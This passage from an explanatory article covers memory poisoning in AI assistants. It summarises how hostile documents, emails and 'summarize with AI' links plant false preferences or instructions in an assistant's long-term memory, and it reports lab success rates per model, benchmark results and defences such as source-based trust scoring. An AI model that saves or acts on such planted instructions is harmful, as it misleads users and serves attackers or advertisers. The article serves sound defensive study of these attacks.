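| Log changes to memory | None announced; the summary may omit details | Users can see a history of changes | No audit entries as of April 2026; stored versions due in September |

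The companies have done the most to show users what the assistant remembers. Microsoft (2025) also announced new controls for managing saved memories, with general release from mid-September 2026. But the companies have moved away from Rehberger's advice on automatic saving. itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025) carries a Microsoft notice that Copilot will remember highlights from users' emails, chats and meetings by default.

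Asking users to confirm before a memory is saved would be about as enforceable as a check on links, at least where the model calls a memory tool and the app can hold the call. The lack of a complete fix for prompt injection is therefore a poor reason to leave memory writes unguarded. But OpenAI warns in its post on links that frequent alerts can train people to click through without thinking, and memory confirmations would presumably have the same effect. They also fit ChatGPT's 2024 design better than its present one, in which a background process rewrites a whole picture of the user and there is no obvious moment to ask.

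Nassi and colleagues propose that Gemini should not update its saved information after a tool has brought in outside data, a rule that wouldn't depend on the user's attention. They estimate that this, together with other measures, would reduce memory poisoning from "very likely" to "unlikely", though they did not test it. The rule would also block some honest requests, such as asking Gemini to remember the flight time in an airline's email. To stop Rehberger's delayed attack, it would have to apply for the rest of the conversation.

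## Does persistent memory widen the attack surface?

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can influence it or take data from it. Whether memory widens that surface matters to the dispute with the vendors. If a planted memory is only one more effect of prompt injection, OpenAI and Google had some reason to put it in a lesser category, but memory needs its own defences if it gives attackers something they would otherwise lack.

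Persistent memory arguably widens the attack surface because a stored injection can influence every new conversation. The assistant also receives the injection as the user's own preference, which the memory feature is designed to make it follow, so a rule against obeying instructions in outside documents no longer clearly applies. The harm can also appear long after the injection. A user who gets a bad recommendation in June has little reason to connect it with a PDF from April, and an investigator who reads the June conversation will find no hostile document in it.

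Memory also adds entry points for attackers. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text can enter an agent's memory. The agent can obey an explicit instruction to save something, apply a standing policy of keeping whatever seems relevant, condense a long conversation when it reaches a size limit, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. An attacker can target any of them. For example, if a false claim keeps recurring in a conversation, the agent may judge it important enough to keep when condensing the conversation.

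### How often models save a planted note

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues published measurements of each stage of the attack. They used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory to plant through it. The documents included court rulings, company filings, emails and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned behaviour, such as a preference, a political belief or an invented illness. In the other 200, it concerned an agent's actions, such as how to handle files. The team tested six models with two memory designs: a memory tool that the model calls, and a separate manager program like the one in Mem0.

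The attack text came from an automated search. One model proposed wordings and another explained why they had failed, and this repeated until a template worked with many documents and many false memories. The search tested wordings on models other than the six reported below, so the results show how well the template worked on models it had not been tuned on.

| Model | Behaviour, memory tool | Behaviour, separate manager | Actions, memory tool | Actions, separate manager |
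|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Claude's advantage came partly from the software around it. In a smaller test of 100 cases, Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the whole set-up, including the system prompt, the memory tool and the way the model receives documents. GPT-5.5 saved the planted memory in 97% of cases with an OpenAI-style set-up, 3% with an Anthropic-style one and 1% with a Google-style one. Claude saved it in 36% of cases with the Anthropic-style set-up and 77% with the OpenAI-style one. The researchers reconstructed some of these set-ups from leaked or inferred prompts, so the rates for the actual products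 may differ.

They also tried the attacks on the companies' websites, using only ones that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Because of how the attacks were chosen, these figures don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, and Claude's 24 is compatible with its much lower rates in the table. The test does show that the laboratory results were not just a product of the simulated set-up.

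### What happens in a later conversation

The system is much more likely to retrieve a saved note, and the model to act on it, when the new conversation is on a related subject. When the user's question was related to a planted behaviour note, the manager program retrieved the note 90% to 95% of the time, and the models then used it in 42% to 85% of conversations. When the question was unrelated, the program retrieved the note only 3% to 8% of the time, and the models used it in 0% to 6% of conversations.

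Multiplying the three stages gives a rough idea of the overall risk. For GPT-5.5 with a memory tool and a related question:

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

So about half of such attacks would succeed in one later conversation. This figure is approximate because the three rates come from different sets of examples. When Pulipaka and colleagues followed the same examples through all three stages, they got 58.0% for GPT-5.5. Across the five models with such figures, the success rate on related questions ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for behaviour and from 3.0% to 66.0% for agent actions, where Claude had the lowest rate. On unrelated questions, it ranged from 0% to 1.0% for behaviour and from 0% to 5.0% for agent actions.

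One exposure to a prompt injection can affect many later conversations, but mostly those on the same subject. For example, a false note about a user's favourite drink will rarely affect the answer to a question about tax.

A less selective retrieval method weakens that protection. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval by similarity never checks whether a memory is trustworthy. In one test by Pulipaka and colleagues, the system always retrieved the five notes most similar to the request from a store of 40 to 60. It retrieved planted notes about agent actions in at least 98% of unrelated tasks, presumably because requests to an agent resemble notes about how it should work. The attack's estimated overall success rate on unrelated tasks reached 27.5% for the worst-affected model.

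### Longer series of tasks

*MemoryDojo*, a benchmark published in November by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), tracks a single planted instruction through a series of tasks. It has 155 such series, called trajectories, each with 3 to 60 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each task starts a new session, and only memory carries information from one to the next. In most runs the attacker's text appeared once, at the end of something the agent read during the first task. The attacker's aims included sending an email to a stranger, transferring $10 and recommending a particular hotel.

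The main tests used the model GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. The researchers began with simple attack texts, then had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, use feedback from practice tasks to revise them for each memory system. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack worked in at least one later session.

| Memory system | One type of task, simple text | One type of task, optimized text | Mixed tasks | Mixed tasks after about 50 earlier chats |
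|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The last column is probably closest to an assistant in daily use. Harmless memories compete with the planted one for retrieval, and every system resisted the attack better once it held about 50 earlier chats. The attack never worked in Letta. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also found attacks harder when the memory store already held correct entries, but it tested older models and an attacker who typed queries directly to the agent.

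These shares are high partly because each run gives the attack many chances. In Memora, with the earlier chats in place, the attack worked in only 5.3% of later tasks but in 45.2% of runs. These figures illustrate the repetition argument that an attack that rarely works in any one session can still be likely to work eventually.

### Is injection the real fault?

One could object that the problem is prompt injection rather than memory, since a model that never treated a stranger's text as its user's instruction would not save the false notes Rehberger planted. On this view, companies should work on preventing injection, which will also reduce memory poisoning.

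Memory design matters a great deal even when the model stays the same, though the objection is right about the cause of most of these attacks. Dash and colleagues ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, in two agent programs. Hermes, which saves memories more freely, stored 66.7% of the planted content, and OpenClaw stored 34.3%. Hermes also puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for it. Once stored, the planted content influenced a later session 64.7% of the time in Hermes and 17.4% in OpenClaw. The researchers supplied many of the hostile texts directly rather than having the agent fetch them, so the gap between the programs is more informative than the rates themselves.

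Yang and colleagues compared immediate and delayed effects. With A-MEM and the optimized text, the attack worked in the original session in 19.4% of runs and in some later session in 71.0%. Many agents therefore did not follow the text when they first read it but did so later, after it had passed through memory. The text had been optimized to produce this delayed effect. With the simple text, the results were mixed, and in Letta and Mem0 fewer runs were affected later than in the first session.

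Some attacks contain no instructions. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a network guide describes entering one's password on a certain site as standard procedure. A model that perfectly ignored instructions in documents might still save this as a useful fact. Hermes stored false facts of this kind in 64.5% of tests, and OpenClaw in 8.3%. This seems to be the best evidence that memory adds a weakness of its own, since a complete fix for prompt injection would not remove it.

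### Files, emails and the delete button

Malicious instructions can also persist outside an assistant's memory. A hostile email stays in the inbox, and an assistant that searches the inbox a month later may read it again. Radware's attack on ChatGPT relied on such an email, and the calendar attack on Gemini did not require persistent memory.

But an email still has a sender, and the app can mark it as outside content each time the assistant reads it, while a memory has usually lost that label. A memory may also enter a conversation without any search, though that difference will shrink as assistants look through mail and files unasked. None of these studies compared a planted memory with the same text left in an inbox, so how much worse the memory is remains a matter of judgement.

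Users can also inspect and delete memories, which they cannot do with an injection they never noticed. This could limit the damage considerably, but there is little evidence either way. Neither Pulipaka and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues systematically tested deletion, correction or review by users.

Their results suggest two difficulties. First, users may get no warning. In 200 agent tasks per model, Claude openly refused to act on a planted note 49 times, while no other model did so more than 12 times. When the other models didn't act on the note, they mostly ignored it, leaving it in memory where it could affect a later, more suitable request. Second, an agent that acts on a planted note may record what it did, which creates a new memory with the same content. In A-MEM with the optimized text, 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one such copy. A user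 who deleted only the original note would have left these copies in place.

### Experimental defences

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save memories from documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a short warning in the system prompt, a longer one improved by automatic search, and markers around each document with a reminder that its contents were untrusted. They then repeated the search for an attack text with the defence switched on, as a determined attacker would. The table shows how often models with a memory tool still saved a false behaviour note under the original attack and the adapted one.

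| Model | Short warning | Improved warning | Markers and reminder | Short warning with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
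| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The improved warning is impressive for a few paragraphs of text, and it did not stop models from saving what users directly asked them to remember. But it protected only some models against the adapted attack. Even the low figures can be misleading, because they may depend on where the attack text is placed. With the markers in place, Kimi saved 3% of false behaviour notes when the attack text was at the end of the document and 58% when it was in the middle.

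Another approach is to scan documents before the assistant reads them. The best scanner that Pulipaka and colleagues tested caught almost every attack without flagging any harmless document. Dash and colleagues got much worse results from four existing injection filters, the best of which caught 67.7%. The kind of attack probably explains much of the difference. The scanner checked for explicit instructions, while the second test included false facts and invented records of past tasks. The best filter caught 84.4% of attacks with recognizable patterns and 42.5% of those without.

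Several newer designs look at where a memory came from instead of what it says. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a system which judges trust from content gives a high score to a confident-sounding injection. Its remedy is to score the source as well and use the lower of the two:

trust = min(source score, content score)

A note then gets no more trust than its source deserves, however well it is worded. The system must also track the source when the assistant rewrites the text, since a summary of a hostile page otherwise looks like the assistant's own note. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), anything derived from untrusted content inherits its low authority. *Ground Truth First* (2026) gives the attack success rate for that design as 0%. Its own, simpler memory store records what third parties say as claims rather than facts, and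 in a small test of 42 trials, the planted claims never came back as facts.

A valid signature shows which component wrote a memory entry, but not whether the entry is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that if an attacker takes over a component that is allowed to write to memory, such as a plugin, its false entries will still carry a valid signature.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

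The best field evidence comes from advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that links to AI assistants it had seen in email traffic over 60 days included 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons offering to summarize a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a message already filled in, which asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software lets any website add such a button.

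Every case involved a real business, "not hackers or scammers". Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the links or how many memories changed. It also could not reproduce some previously reported behaviours in Copilot, which suggests some of these links no longer work there.

Unlike the instructions in Rehberger's documents, the request planted by these links arrives in the user's own message, so a defence that accepts only what the user typed would probably let it through. A system that tracks sources might well record the user as the source. In laboratory tests, Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial messages were among the easiest false memories to plant, and that models later used product promotions more often than any other type.

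No public report seems to confirm that criminals have poisoned the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, though the delay between an attack and its effects would make such a case easy to miss. Yang and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security company Socket as a sign of the risk from agent memory. The report covers TrapDoor, a campaign that spread cryptocurrency-stealing code through 34 software packages, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether the campaign changed any assistant's memory.

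No published memory-poisoning tests seem to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models either, although the companies may have run their own. Newer models may resist better, but it isn't safe to assume so, because without added defences GPT-5.5 saved false behaviour notes as readily as GPT-5.4.
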